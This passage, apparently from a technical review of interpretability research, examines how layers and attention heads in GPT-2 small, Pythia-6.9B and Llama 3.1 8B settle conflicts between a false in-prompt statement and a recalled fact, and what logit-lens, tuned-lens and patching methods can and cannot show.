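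The three reproductions are not fully independent of one another. Maria Heuss of the University of Amsterdam co-authored all of them, and each builds on the experiments of Ortu and colleagues. An implementation written from scratch, with new prompts from CounterFact, would be a stronger test.

### Pythia-6.9B

Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers, and its two scores stay low for longer. Dotsinski and colleagues found that the layers up to about 17 have relatively little effect on either answer compared with later layers. As in GPT-2 small, attention blocks contribute more to the margin than MLP blocks do, but their individual contributions are smaller and spread over more layers, so no single layer stands out as layers 7 and 9 do in the smaller model.

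Ortu and colleagues describe their Pythia results a little differently in an appendix caption, where they write that attention mainly influences "early layer processing" and that MLP blocks contribute more to the factual token in the final layers. They do not reconcile this with their claim that only late layers take part in the competition. Dotsinski and colleagues report that their own Pythia results match the original ones, with attention dominant, so the caption may describe the plot poorly.

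The copied answer wins less often in Pythia-6.9B, where Ortu and colleagues report that the fact wins 30% of the time, compared with 4% in GPT-2 small. The filter fault can explain little of this gap, because the fact still won only about 5% of the time in GPT-2 small on the cleaned prompts. The average margin is also a poorer guide to a typical prompt in Pythia-6.9B, because even when "Rome" pulls ahead on average, it doesn't win on a large minority of prompts.

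### Llama 3.1 8B

Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, is about the same size as Pythia-6.9B and also has 32 layers. Dotsinski and colleagues expected a similar profile, with early layers that matter less. The difference turned out to be much sharper:

- For the first 15 layers, the scores of both answers show practically no change.
- They then rise slowly until about layer 20, where the curves begin to resemble Pythia's.
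- The attention and MLP blocks contribute very little to the margin until about layer 23.
- The last layer alone supplies about half of the final logit of each answer.

So the scores start to rise several layers before the blocks favour one answer over the other. In those layers, "Rome" and "Paris" must be rising more or less together. Perhaps the model first narrows the options to the right kind of word, such as a place name, and chooses between the candidates later. The curves for two tokens cannot confirm this, because they would look the same whether the scores rose for all place names or for every word in the vocabulary.

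The jump in the last layer is just as ambiguous. Suppose the final logits are 16 for "Rome" and 14 for "Paris". If they were 8 and 7 after the previous layer, the last layer doubled both and raised the margin from 1 to 2, which moves the odds in favor of "Rome" from about 2.7 to 1 to about 7.4 to 1. If they were 8 and 6, the last layer added 8 to each and left the odds unchanged. In both cases, the last layer adds about half of each final logit, and "Rome" was already ahead. A large jump in both logits is therefore not evidence that the last layer decides between the two answers.

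The table compares the three models. The layer numbers are approximate, and the shares in the last column come from different sets of prompts.

| Model | Layers | Early stretch with little effect | Later layers | Share of prompts won by the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | layers 0–4 | margin grows from layer 5, with attention peaks in layers 7 and 9 | 4.98% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | up to about layer 17 | many small contributions to the margin | 30% |
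| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | first 15 layers | scores rise slowly to layer 20; blocks affect the margin from about layer 23 | 15% |

The quiet stretch covers about 40% of the layers in GPT-2 small and about half in the two larger models. In Llama, the blocks begin to separate the answers only after roughly 70% of the layers. Three models are too few to establish a trend with size, especially when Pythia and Llama differ so much. A later start also doesn't consistently favor either answer. The fact wins more often in both larger models than in GPT-2 small, but it wins about twice as often in Pythia as in Llama, where the answers separate later.

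It is also unclear which prompts produced the Llama curves. Dotsinski and colleagues built a set of 13,120 prompts for this model, but according to the caption, their main plot uses the GPT-2 prompts. If the caption is right, the filter for that plot tested whether GPT-2 small recalls each fact, not whether Llama does. Llama probably recalls most of the same facts, so the effect may be small, but the paper doesn't report its size.

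Dotsinski and colleagues find the jump in the last layer hard to explain and suggest that it may come from a process their methods do not capture. For the 15 silent layers, they consider the simpler possibility that the logit lens is unreliable in larger models and misses information that is already there.

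## What can a readout at an early layer show?

The doubt about the logit lens in Llama's early layers also applies to GPT-2 small. Ortu and colleagues use early readouts from that model to support one of their main claims, that the first layers encode the fact at the subject position and the counterfactual at the attribute position. In the running example, "Paris" would be encoded at "Eiffel Tower" and "Rome" at the word "Rome". But a word can score high in an early layer because it is already in the prompt, and a score can be low even when the layer holds information that later layers use.

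### Scores by position and layer

The layer curves cover only the last position. Ortu and colleagues also applied the lens at the other positions and drew two heatmaps, one for each answer. The colour of each cell shows the average logit at one position and layer.

In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the two answers score highest in different places:

- The factual token scores highest at the subject. The first MLP block raises its average logit there from 0.38 to 0.74 in the first sentence, and from 0.9 to 1.93 in the second.
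- The counterfactual token scores highest at the attribute position. It is among the 20 top-scoring tokens there in the first five layers, then drops to between 20th and 70th.

In late layers, both answers score highest at the last position. The factual token also scores high at the first "in", just before "Rome". This is the easiest part of the heatmaps to interpret. Attention doesn't reach later tokens, so the model has only "Redefine: The Eiffel Tower is in" to work with there. "Paris" is the natural prediction because this text is almost the base prompt.

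The early scores at the subject are harder to interpret. The first MLP block adds 0.36 to the logit of "Paris" in one sentence and 1.03 in the other. These increases would multiply the odds of "Paris" against any other token by about 1.4 and 2.8 if all other logits stayed the same, but those may rise too. Ortu and colleagues give no matching figures for the counterfactual token at the subject.

The subject has the same words in both sentences, but the factual token's score starts at 0.38 in one and 0.9 in the other, before any MLP block has run. Only the first attention block and the words' positions in the sequence can cause this gap. So part of the factual token's score in the second sentence does not come from the MLP enrichment that Geva and colleagues described.

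### One matrix for input and output

An embedding matrix turns each input token into the vector x(0). In GPT-2, this matrix is the same as the unembedding matrix W_U, so the lens scores "Rome" with the same vector that enters the model at "Rome". Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B have separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

None of the studies of the Redefine prompt discusses what this means for early readouts, but it follows from the architecture. Leave aside normalisation and the vector that GPT-2 adds for a token's place in the sequence. Before the first layer, the stream at "Rome" is then just u, the vector for "Rome", and the lens gives "Rome" a score of

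u · u = |u|²,

which is the squared length of the vector. Another token, with vector v, gets

u · v = |u| |v| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. If all the vectors have the same length, no token can score higher than "Rome". The lens names the word that is already there, before the model has done anything with it. Related words such as "Paris" may also score well, because their vectors tend to point in similar directions.

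This invented example uses vectors of two numbers. The input vector at "Rome" is (2, 1), and the last two columns give its dot product with each token's output vector.

| Token | Output vector if shared with input | Separate output vector | Score, shared | Score, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rome" | (2, 1) | (−1, 1) | 5 | −1 |
| "Paris" | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| "." | (−2, 1) | (2, 0) | −3 | 4 |

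With the shared matrix, "Rome" scores highest at its own position and the full stop scores lowest, although a full stop comes next in the Redefine prompt. The model's layers have to correct this. With separate matrices, the full stop can score highest from the start.

The ranks in GPT-2 small fit this explanation. "Rome" starts near the top of a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and falls as later layers turn the vector into a prediction of the next word. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in BLOOM and OPT 125M, where the lens often ranks the input token first in more than half of the layers. Both models also share one matrix between input and output, although Belrose and colleagues do not give this as the reason.

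The early score of "Rome" at the attribute position adds little to what we already know from the prompt. The word "Rome" is at that position, so information about it must be there too. A simple control would be to score other words at their own positions, such as "Tower" at "Tower". If they rank as high as "Rome" does, the high score is not specific to the false statement.

Pythia and Llama have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and their early scores are weak or near zero, as one would expect if sharing a single matrix produces much of the early signal in GPT-2 small. However, the three models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test that explanation.

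### Subjects that contain the answer

A shared matrix can raise the factual token's score in the same way if the subject contains the answer. For example, the subject "Nintendo DS Lite" begins with the answer, "Nintendo". GPT-2's tokens include the space before a word, and the name follows a space in both sentences, so the lens scores the same token that appears in the subject. The score for "Nintendo" at that position can therefore be high without any recall.

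Campregher and colleagues found that the subject contains the answer in 6,229 of the 10,000 GPT-2 prompts (62.3%). They counted any matching string of letters, so "Australian" would count as containing "Australia" even though GPT-2 has different tokens for the two. The share of subjects with the exact answer token may therefore be slightly lower.

The Pythia data contain only 2,855 such prompts out of 10,000. Campregher and colleagues suggest that the selection of prompts caused this difference, since a small model completes more prompts correctly when the name reveals the answer, while a larger one also recalls harder facts.

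The average score at the subject could come entirely from the prompts that contain the answer. After the first MLP block, the average is 1.93 at the subject in the second sentence. If the factual token averaged zero on the other 37.7% of prompts, it would need to average about 3.1 on the prompts that contain the answer to produce this figure.

Dotsinski and colleagues provide evidence that the signal does depend on them. They used an automatic classifier to sort the GPT-2 prompts into 26 subject areas and drew separate heatmaps. Prompts about vehicles, where product names usually begin with the maker's name, produced nearly the same pattern as the original study. For "Arts and Entertainment", neither answer scored high at the subject. These prompts concern, for example, a celebrity's citizenship or the original language of a film, and the name rarely gives the answer. Dotsinski and colleagues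 conclude that the apparent role of the subject is spurious and doesn't extend to prompts where the subject lacks the answer.

The comparison is only suggestive, because the subject areas also differ in the kind of answer required. Company names might be easier to read out early than nationalities or languages. A better test would compare prompts with the same relation, such as who makes a product, with and without the maker's name in the subject. Campregher and colleagues split the data by whether the subject contains the answer, but used the split to study changes to attention, not to draw heatmaps.

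The rises from 0.38 to 0.74 and from 0.9 to 1.93 occur across the first MLP block, so the input vector alone cannot explain them. The block may add associations from training. It may also strengthen the vector of a token already present, which would have the same effect on the average when most subjects contain the answer.

The subject signal does not appear in Pythia-6.9B. Dotsinski and colleagues found low scores at the subject in every layer, and they point out that the original study's own Pythia plot does not support the claim either. The factual token scores higher at the words of the first relation, "is in", especially at "in". Scores in Llama 3.1 8B peak at the same position. The model first has to predict the place there, so a high score for "Paris" is an ordinary next-word prediction.

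Pythia's data contain fewer subjects that include the answer, and the model has separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Both differences should weaken a score that comes from repeating the input, so comparing Pythia with GPT-2 small cannot show how much each difference contributes.

None of this refutes the account in which early MLP blocks enrich the subject. Meng, Geva and their colleagues based that account largely on interventions in other models. Ortu and colleagues present their heatmap as consistent with that work, but it supports the account much less than it seems to.

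### What a low score can miss

A token's logit depends on a single direction in the residual stream, so the vector can change in many ways without changing the logits of "Rome" or "Paris".

Suppose a model has three dimensions, and its output vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1, 0) for "Rome". An early layer stores the location of the Eiffel Tower in the third dimension, as (0, 0, 1). The lens gives both cities a score of zero, so the fact seems absent. A later block then copies the third number into the first, which gives (1, 0, 1), and "Paris" now scores 1. "Paris" first shows up in the lens at the later block, although the early vector already determined the answer.

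In experiments on real models, Geva and colleagues found that attention blocks could extract the right answer from the subject position even though the answer ranked only about 1,000th there on average. Someone who looked only at the top 20 tokens would have missed it.

A readout of the whole vocabulary can also be misleading because the lens favours some tokens over others whatever the text. Belrose and colleagues compared how often the lens predicts each token at a given layer with how often the model predicts it at the output, averaged over many texts. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers. The outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models in their test differ by only 0.0068 bits. On a single Redefine prompt, the lens's bias can easily change the sign of a small early margin.

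### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the *tuned lens* to correct these problems. It adds a trained step before the model's own output step:

logits at layer *l* = W_U · norm(A(*l*) · x(*l*) + b(*l*)).

Each layer has its own matrix A(*l*) and vector b(*l*), which together form a "translator". If A(*l*) leaves every vector unchanged and b(*l*) is zero, the result is the ordinary logit lens.

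The logit lens leaves out what later layers add, which may include a similar vector for every text. b(*l*) corrects for this by adding the average of what those layers contribute. A(*l*) corrects for changes in how the model represents information. Belrose and colleagues found that the patterns of variation in the stream differ more between layers that are further apart, and often change sharply at the last layer. In the three-dimensional example, a suitable matrix would move the third number into the first position, so that "Paris" becomes visible in the early layer.

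To train the translators, Belrose and colleagues keep the model fixed and run it on ordinary text. They adjust A(*l*) and b(*l*) to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. For GPT-2 small, each matrix A(*l*) has 768 × 768 (about 590,000) adjustable numbers.

The tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens in every model tested, and with much less bias. On one passage in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, while the tuned lens did.

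But a translator may also perform a step that the model itself only performs later. Suppose attention has brought some trace of "Eiffel" to the last position by layer 3, but the model doesn't turn it into "Paris" until layer 9. In ordinary text, that trace often occurs when the model's final prediction is "Paris". Training would then reward the layer 3 translator for turning the trace into "Paris", and the tuned lens would show "Paris" six layers before the model computes it.

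Belrose and colleagues argue that their method does not reward the translator for learning anything the model hasn't learned, because it trains on the model's own final predictions and not on the correct answers. This is a good reply to the worry that the lens might add facts of its own, but it does not show at which layer the model computes the answer, because the final predictions include the results of every later layer.

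They also tested whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, they removed one direction at a time from the stream and measured the effect on the lens and on the model's output. The two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. So the lens uses information that the model also uses, though the model may need several more layers to turn it into an answer. In a further test on Pythia-160M, changes to the stream affected the lens and the output less similarly at early layers than at late ones.

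The Redefine prompt makes the timing problem worse. The translators learn from ordinary text, where a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower usually ends in "Paris". On a Redefine prompt, they might produce an early lead for "Paris" that the model itself never has.

Belrose and colleagues tested another kind of misleading prompt. They gave three small models worked examples with wrong labels, followed by a new item to classify. Under the tuned lens, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the final one, as if the models had first found the right answer and then followed the bad examples. The lens's trained translators may have contributed to the early peak, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because earlier work found a similar pattern in other models using the logit lens, which needs no training.

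At the subject position, the tuned lens has the opposite weakness. It learns to predict the next word, and after "Eiffel Tower" the next word is "is". Even if the vector there contains "Paris", training doesn't push the translator to bring it out, and may lead it to filter "Paris" out. The tuned lens is therefore a poor way to test whether the subject position holds the fact.

### Are Llama's quiet layers real?

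Dotsinski and colleagues leave open whether the 15 quiet early layers of Llama 3.1 8B are really quiet or only appear so because the logit lens is faulty, and they suggest using the tuned lens to find out. In support of the second possibility, they cite Belrose and colleagues as evidence that the logit lens is unreliable in larger models. However, the failures that Belrose and colleagues report do not depend on size in this way. The logit lens also fails on OPT 125M, which is about as small as GPT-2 small. The type of model seems to matter more than its size.

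The answer also depends on the position:

- **Attribute position.** The low scores here cannot mean that information about "Rome" is missing. Llama copies the counterfactual token on most of the prompts, and it can only get the word from this position. The vector must therefore identify "Rome" from the start, but in a form that W_U does not turn into a high score for "Rome". With separate matrices, this is no surprise.
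- **Last position.** Here the low scores may well be real, because nothing about either city can be there until attention brings it.
- **Subject position.** Early MLP blocks may or may not have added "Paris" in a form that the lens misses, and the scores cannot distinguish between the two.

If the code of Dotsinski and colleagues left out the normalisation, as their printed formula does, a difference in scale could also produce low early scores and a jump in the last layer. This is unlikely, and comparing the tokens' ranks would rule it out, because rescaling a vector doesn't change the order of its scores.

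Newer work makes it less likely that a better lens would find readable content in all the quiet layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and a new *Jacobian lens* on Anthropic's Claude models. To build the Jacobian lens, they measured how a small change to the stream at a given layer affects the final stream, at the same position and later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J(*l*) for each layer, then computed the scores as W_U · norm(J(*l*) · x(*l*)). Unlike the tuned lens's matrix, J(*l*) is not trained to predict the output.

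None of the three lenses gave meaningful readouts in roughly the first third of the layers. The tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing there. The lens's better predictions came almost entirely from b(*l*), which is the same for every text, so it was essentially predicting common words regardless of the prompt. Its success at predicting the output in the earliest layers is therefore not evidence that it detected an answer there.

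The lenses differed more in the middle of the model. Between about 38% and 58% of the way through, the Jacobian lens began to reveal concepts that the model was using but had not written, while the logit lens mostly missed them. The logit lens became useful at about 62%. The tuned lens was worse than both at finding these concepts because it tended to show the model's final answer instead.

If Llama followed the same proportions, the Jacobian lens might reveal something from about layer 12, a few layers before the logit lens shows any change. The first 11 or so layers would be unreadable with all three lenses. This is a rough guess, because Gurnee and colleagues did not report results for Llama in this comparison, and their prompts did not set a false statement against a known fact.

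They do not conclude that the early layers are empty. The Jacobian lens may fail at that depth, or those layers may contain nothing yet that the model could put into words. One of their experiments shows that a layer can carry information that the lens doesn't reveal. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and followed them with a blend of the input vectors for two countries, in varying proportions. In the early layers, the stream at that position changed smoothly with the proportions, so it carried information about which countries were in the blend. Yet in the very first layers, neither country ranked high under the Jacobian lens, even when the input was a single country.

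From about 38% of the way through, the stream stopped following the blend smoothly and instead switched sharply from one country to the other. Gurnee and colleagues measured this without any lens, which suggests that the model's processing itself changes around the depth where readouts become meaningful. Early layers can do different work from later ones and still hold information that later layers need. To find out whether the answer depends on that information, researchers have to change the early layers and watch the output, as in activation patching.

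| Early readout | What it supports | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| "Rome" ranks high at the attribute position in GPT-2 small | The vector still resembles the word at that position | That the model has begun to copy it |
| The factual token scores high at the subject in GPT-2 small | The vector points towards the answer | Recall from training, if the subject contains the answer |
| Both answers score low at the last position | Neither answer is yet in a form that W_U can read there | That earlier positions hold no information about them |
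| Both answers score low at every position, as in Llama 3.1 8B | The logit lens cannot read these layers | That the layers are inactive |
| The tuned lens ranks an answer high | The answer is predictable from the vector, or common in any text | That the model has already worked it out |

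## What do causal experiments say about the earlier layers?

In a causal experiment, researchers change something inside the model and record how the output changes. Such an intervention tests whether the model would still answer "Rome" if a vector were different, while the logit lens shows only whether that vector already points towards "Rome".

### How the interventions work

*Activation patching* needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Take the Redefine prompt with "Rome" and a second version with "Madrid". Researchers then:

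1. run the model on the "Madrid" prompt and store its internal vectors;
2. run it on the "Rome" prompt, but replace the vector at one position and layer with the stored one;
3. let the rest of the model run and compare the answer with that of the unmodified run.

If the model now answers "Madrid", its output depends on the vector they replaced. At the two ends of the network, the result follows from the architecture alone:

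| Position of the replaced vector | Before the first layer | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute position | Same output as for the "Madrid" prompt | No change |
| Last position | No change | Same output as for the "Madrid" prompt |

Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the attribute position, so replacing that vector turns one prompt into the other. After the last layer, only the vector at the last position affects the prediction. In between, attention must move information about the city from the attribute position to the last position, and patching each layer in turn shows at which layers this happens.

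A patch at the last position in a very early layer will therefore have no effect, even if the early layers do important processing at other positions. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports an example with instructions to avoid a certain word. Patching one position changed the word's probability by less than 0.01 in layers 0–17, but by up to 0.38 in the last layers. After an early patch, later layers could still get the instruction from other positions.

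The layer where a model *writes* an answer can thus differ from the layer where it *determines* the answer. Late attention blocks write "Rome" at the last position, but the vector at the attribute position determines that they write "Rome" and not "Madrid". Neither finding explains why the model copies "Rome" instead of recalling "Paris". To investigate this, researchers need a second prompt that leads the model to answer with the recalled fact, such as one whose false statement is about a different building.

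*Path patching* measures the effect of one route through the network while holding others fixed. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) record the output of every head on a prompt with a false answer, then again with a marker for an unknown word in place of that answer. They then rerun the original prompt, taking one head's output from the altered prompt and fixing every other head at its original output. The change in the prediction is that head's effect, excluding any effect it has through other heads.

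Like logit attribution, this version would give a previous-token head a score of zero, because the head's output can reach the last position only through other heads, which are held fixed. To find such a head, researchers have to measure its effect on the input of a copying head, then work backwards.

*Attention knockout* blocks one position from reading another. A head computes its attention weights from raw scores, one for each position it can read. Geva and colleagues set the blocked position's score to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero and raises the others. If the weights were 0.6 for "Rome", 0.3 for "Tower" and 0.1 for "in", blocking "Rome" would raise "Tower" to 0.75 and "in" to 0.25. "Paris" might then gain partly because more information arrives from "Tower". Jin and colleagues describe setting the weight itself to zero, which would leave the other two at 0.3 and 0.1.

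### Recall without a conflicting statement

The 2022 and 2023 studies by Meng, Geva and their colleagues used ordinary factual prompts with no false statements. Meng and colleagues used *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching in which the two runs differ only in the noise added to the subject. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, restoring a vector at the last subject token helped most at layer 15. The effect of attention at the end of the prompt peaked later, around layer 32.

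The figures for separate MLP and attention blocks are less precise about depth. Restoring a single block's output had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten consecutive blocks at once. Their strongest MLP result at the subject is centred on layer 17, but the window covers layers 13 to 22, so the effect can't be attributed to a single layer.

In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a vector at the subject while holding the MLP blocks at that token to their outputs from the noisy run. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention blocks fixed instead produced no such change. The lowest layers evidently supply the input that later MLP blocks use to retrieve the fact.

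Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to find out when this information leaves the subject. They blocked attention in nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information could otherwise pass between the same two positions in a neighbouring layer. Blocking attention to the subject did the most damage in the middle and upper layers. They distinguish knockout, which tests where information moves, from causal tracing, which tests where it is located.

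They also tested whether late attention blocks need the early processing. They replaced the vectors these blocks read with vectors from an earlier layer and counted how often attention still produced the answer as its top token. Using early vectors at the subject lowered this rate by up to 50%. At the other positions, nearly all of the necessary processing happened in the first layer. The rate was 0.05 with raw input vectors at those positions and 0.59 with vectors from after the first layer. The first layer can therefore be essential to an answer that appears at the last position dozens of layers later.

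Other studies limit how far these results apply:

- **Position.** Meng and colleagues found prompts where the last subject token was not decisive. For the maker of "Windows Media Player", the important token was "Windows". The Redefine data for GPT-2 contain many product names of this kind.
- **Architecture.** *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeats the tracing in GPT-J and finds a similar structure, plus a strong effect of attention in the earliest layers at the last subject token. The paper suggests that the model is assembling the subject's name there, since path-dependent tests did not show attention to be important for recall itself. In Qwen-based models, however, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way* reports that early attention at this token contributes more to recall than the MLP blocks do.
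- **Storage.** *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) shows that researchers can change a fact by editing weights outside the places where tracing locates it. A large tracing effect means that the prediction depends on a vector, not that the nearest weights are the only ones that hold the fact.

None of this work used GPT-2 small, the model with the clearest Redefine results. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) studied it in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, using 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". Under the logit lens, the country becomes noticeable at the last position in layer 9, and the capital passes it in layer 10. In path patching, heads L9H8 and L10H0 had the largest positive effect on the right answer. Both carry the country's name to the last position, and a late MLP block then turns "France" into "Paris".

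On this account, GPT-2 small does more of the recall at the last position than Geva and colleagues found in larger models. L9H8 can map some countries to their capitals from the country's raw input vector, without enrichment. But Lv and colleagues patched the paths from each head to the final stream, which makes early preparation at the country's position hard to detect. In both accounts, late layers need information about the subject from an earlier position, but the accounts differ on how much that information has been processed by then.

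### How copying depends on earlier layers

Copying has its own early step, because the induction head that writes "Rome" could not find a match without the previous-token head.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) traces a similar sequence in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The prompts describe objects in numbered boxes, and the model has to name an object in a given box. Path patching over 200 examples, from the output backwards, found these steps:

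- In the middle layers, heads at the box number in the question attend to the earlier mention of that number and pick up its position in the text.
- In later layers, heads at the last position attend to the box number in the question and collect this information.
- Slightly later still, other heads use it to attend to the right object and raise its logit.

Logit attribution would assign most of the credit to the final group, even though the middle layers determine which object that group copies. The Redefine prompt repeats a whole phrase, so simpler matching can be enough, and its circuit doesn't necessarily have the same steps.

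Newer patching studies also suggest that a copied answer comes from the attribute position. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models on facts stated only in the prompt. The answer depended on the position where the prompt stated the value, and the subject's position held no copy of it. This fits an account in which "Rome" moves from the attribute position to the last position without first being added to the vector at "Eiffel Tower". However, these prompts did not contradict anything the models had learned.

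*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) gives a rough idea of the layer at which such a source stops affecting the answer. The models had to look up a chain of invented facts in the prompt and state each step. Patching a stated step changed the final answer most in the early and middle layers. The effect disappeared by layer 20 of 36 in a 4-billion-parameter model and by layers 12–16 of 28 in a smaller one. By then, later parts of the text had already used the information. So patching the source works in layers where patching the last position would do little.

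These results count against a strong reading of Ortu and colleagues' claim that competition takes place "in late, but not early layers". The two answers' scores at the last position may separate in late layers, but both answers can depend on vectors that earlier layers computed at other positions.

### When the prompt contradicts a known fact

Jin and colleagues ran interventions on prompts that state a false capital, such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" They used only countries whose capitals the model knew, so the prompt conflicted with what the model remembered. GPT-2 XL gave the remembered capital in 59.2% of cases and GPT-J in 37.5%, so neither the remembered capital nor the one in the prompt came out nearly as often as "Rome" does in GPT-2 small.

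The first experiments set the outputs of attention or MLP blocks to zero, five layers at a time, at one part of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, removing early MLP blocks greatly affected the prediction, while removing late ones had little or no effect. Attention mattered most at the last position, in the middle and late layers. Both patterns held whether the model recalled the true capital or copied the false one, so early MLP blocks matter for the copied answer too, even though the false city is already in the prompt.

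Next, they blocked attention from the last position to each part of the prompt, nine layers at a time. In early to middle layers, blocking the relation in the question ("capital of") lowered the probability of the model's answer. Blocking the country in the question did the same in slightly later layers. In the middle to late layers, blocking parts of the false statement began to affect the answer. When the model was going to give the true answer, blocking the false city raised that answer's probability, but blocking the country in the false statement lowered it.

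The model therefore copies the false capital from the false statement and also uses the statement's mention of the country to recall the true capital. In the Redefine prompt, the first "Eiffel Tower" may likewise help produce "Paris", even though it appears in the sentence that names Rome.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the conflict arises when late heads bring the two answers together at the last position. They found that attention blocks produce the final answer mainly in layers 24–48 of GPT-2 XL. They got this range by reading out each block's output, so it shows where attention writes the answer but not everything the answer depends on.

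Better evidence for the influence of late heads comes from removing them. Jin and colleagues used path patching to rank "memory heads", which favour the true answer, and "context heads", which favour the false one. They then set the outputs of some heads to zero:

| Model | True answer, unmodified | True answer, context heads removed | False answer, unmodified | False answer, memory heads removed |
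|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2% | 97.9% | 40.8% | 68.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.5% | 93.3% | 62.5% | 99.3% |

A limited set of heads can therefore change which answer scores higher, but this doesn't show that the choice begins with them. The ranking favours heads whose effects don't depend on other heads, so it would miss an earlier head that controls where they attend.

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) offers evidence for such earlier influence. When the authors changed the type of conflicting text, half of the most influential context heads had the opposite effect. The authors suggest that a component's role depends on what previous layers have put into the residual stream. If so, a label such as "context head" describes how a head behaves on certain inputs.

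In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) studied the model's choice between the sources separately from the answers. Their prompts stated a false capital and told the model either to ignore the context or to follow it. They studied the choice by patching between prompts that differed only in this instruction. For each answer, they kept the instruction fixed and changed the country in the question or the false capital.

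Minder and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 on this task and found a single direction in one layer that encoded which source the model would follow. Changing the vector along this direction also switched the source in the original base models, without an explicit instruction. The choice can therefore have a separate location from the heads that write either city. However, they searched for important layers by patching attention outputs only at the last position, so they could have missed preparation elsewhere.

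### False examples in the prompt

Related work uses many false labels instead of the Redefine prompt's single false statement. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, all with wrong labels, followed by a new item. They compared the results with those for correct labels on 14 datasets. Under the logit lens, accuracy was similar in the early layers for both kinds of prompt, then diverged at a "critical layer", which they define as the layer where the gap first reaches half its final size.

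They then removed all of GPT-J's blocks after layer 16 by setting them to zero, which raised accuracy with false labels from 37.4% to 47.7%. Removing only the attention heads in those layers gave almost the same result, 47.6%, while removing only the MLP blocks gave 38.0%. Removing late attention raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy by only about four points and did not help GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters.

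Halawi and colleagues next looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier items in the same class as the new one. Removing the five strongest such heads from GPT-J cut the accuracy gap between true and false labels by an average of 38.9%, while removing five random heads had little effect. These are late heads that copy false information, much like the heads that copy "Rome". They also depend on earlier layers, because a head can select labels by class only if the model has already encoded each item's class. Most of the gap remained, so other components must also contribute.

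*In-Context Fixation* (2026) finds a strong effect in the middle of a smaller model, Pythia-1B. The researchers took attention outputs from a run with correct labels and inserted them into a run with misleading ones. Replacing the outputs of four heads, spread over three of the 16 layers, recovered 87.6% of the difference. Heads in layer 7 had, on average, 5.2 times the effect of heads in other layers. Path patching indicated that the important layers mostly act in parallel, so layer 7 does more than prepare the input for layers 10 and 11.

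### How do the layers compare with the logit-lens results?

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), which allows a comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, studies conflicts between old and new versions of a stored fact, so the model doesn't need to copy either answer. The researchers patched a single token's vector from a "temporal" version of each prompt into the standard version. In four models with 28 or 32 layers, patching in the first 60% of the layers almost never changed the answer. The shift to layers where patching did change the answer was sharp, and came slightly later in Llama and Mistral than in two Qwen models.

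| Model | Type of conflict | Method | Where the effect begins or is strongest | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Redefine prompt | Logit lens | layer 5 of 12 | 42% |
| Pythia-6.9B | Redefine prompt | Logit lens | about layer 17 of 32 | 53% |
| Pythia-6.9B | False labels | Logit lens | layer 9 of 32 | 28% |
| Pythia-1B | False labels | Patching | layer 7 of 16 | 44% |
| GPT-J | False labels | Logit lens | layers 13–14 of 28 | 48% |
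| Llama 3.1 8B | Redefine prompt | Logit attribution | about layer 23 of 32 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Old and new facts | Patching | after about layer 19 of 32 | over 60% |

The results disagree most clearly in Pythia-6.9B, where false labels take effect about eight layers before the answers to the Redefine prompt separate. The measures may explain part of this gap, because accuracy can change as soon as one label scores slightly higher than another, whereas a small early lead doesn't show up in a plot of average logits. The tasks also differ, and dozens of consistent false labels may affect the model sooner than a single false sentence.

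In Llama 3.1 8B, patching and attribution both point to the later layers, although only one of the two studies involves copying. This makes it less likely that the late separation on Redefine prompts is only an artifact of the logit lens. But the patch replaced the vector of a single token, so its weak effect in early layers does not show how much the answer depends on early processing at other positions.

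## Which attention heads favour the fact, and how?

In GPT-2 small, heads L10H7 and L11H10 suppress the copied answer most. Ortu and colleagues identified them by splitting the margin at the last position into each head's contribution. Both heads attend to "Rome" in the false statement and lower its score, rather than retrieving "Paris" from the subject. Researchers disagree about whether the heads act against false answers specifically or against copying of any kind.

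### The heads on each side

Only a few of the model's 144 heads have a large effect on the margin. Ortu and colleagues name these:

| Heads | Favour | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
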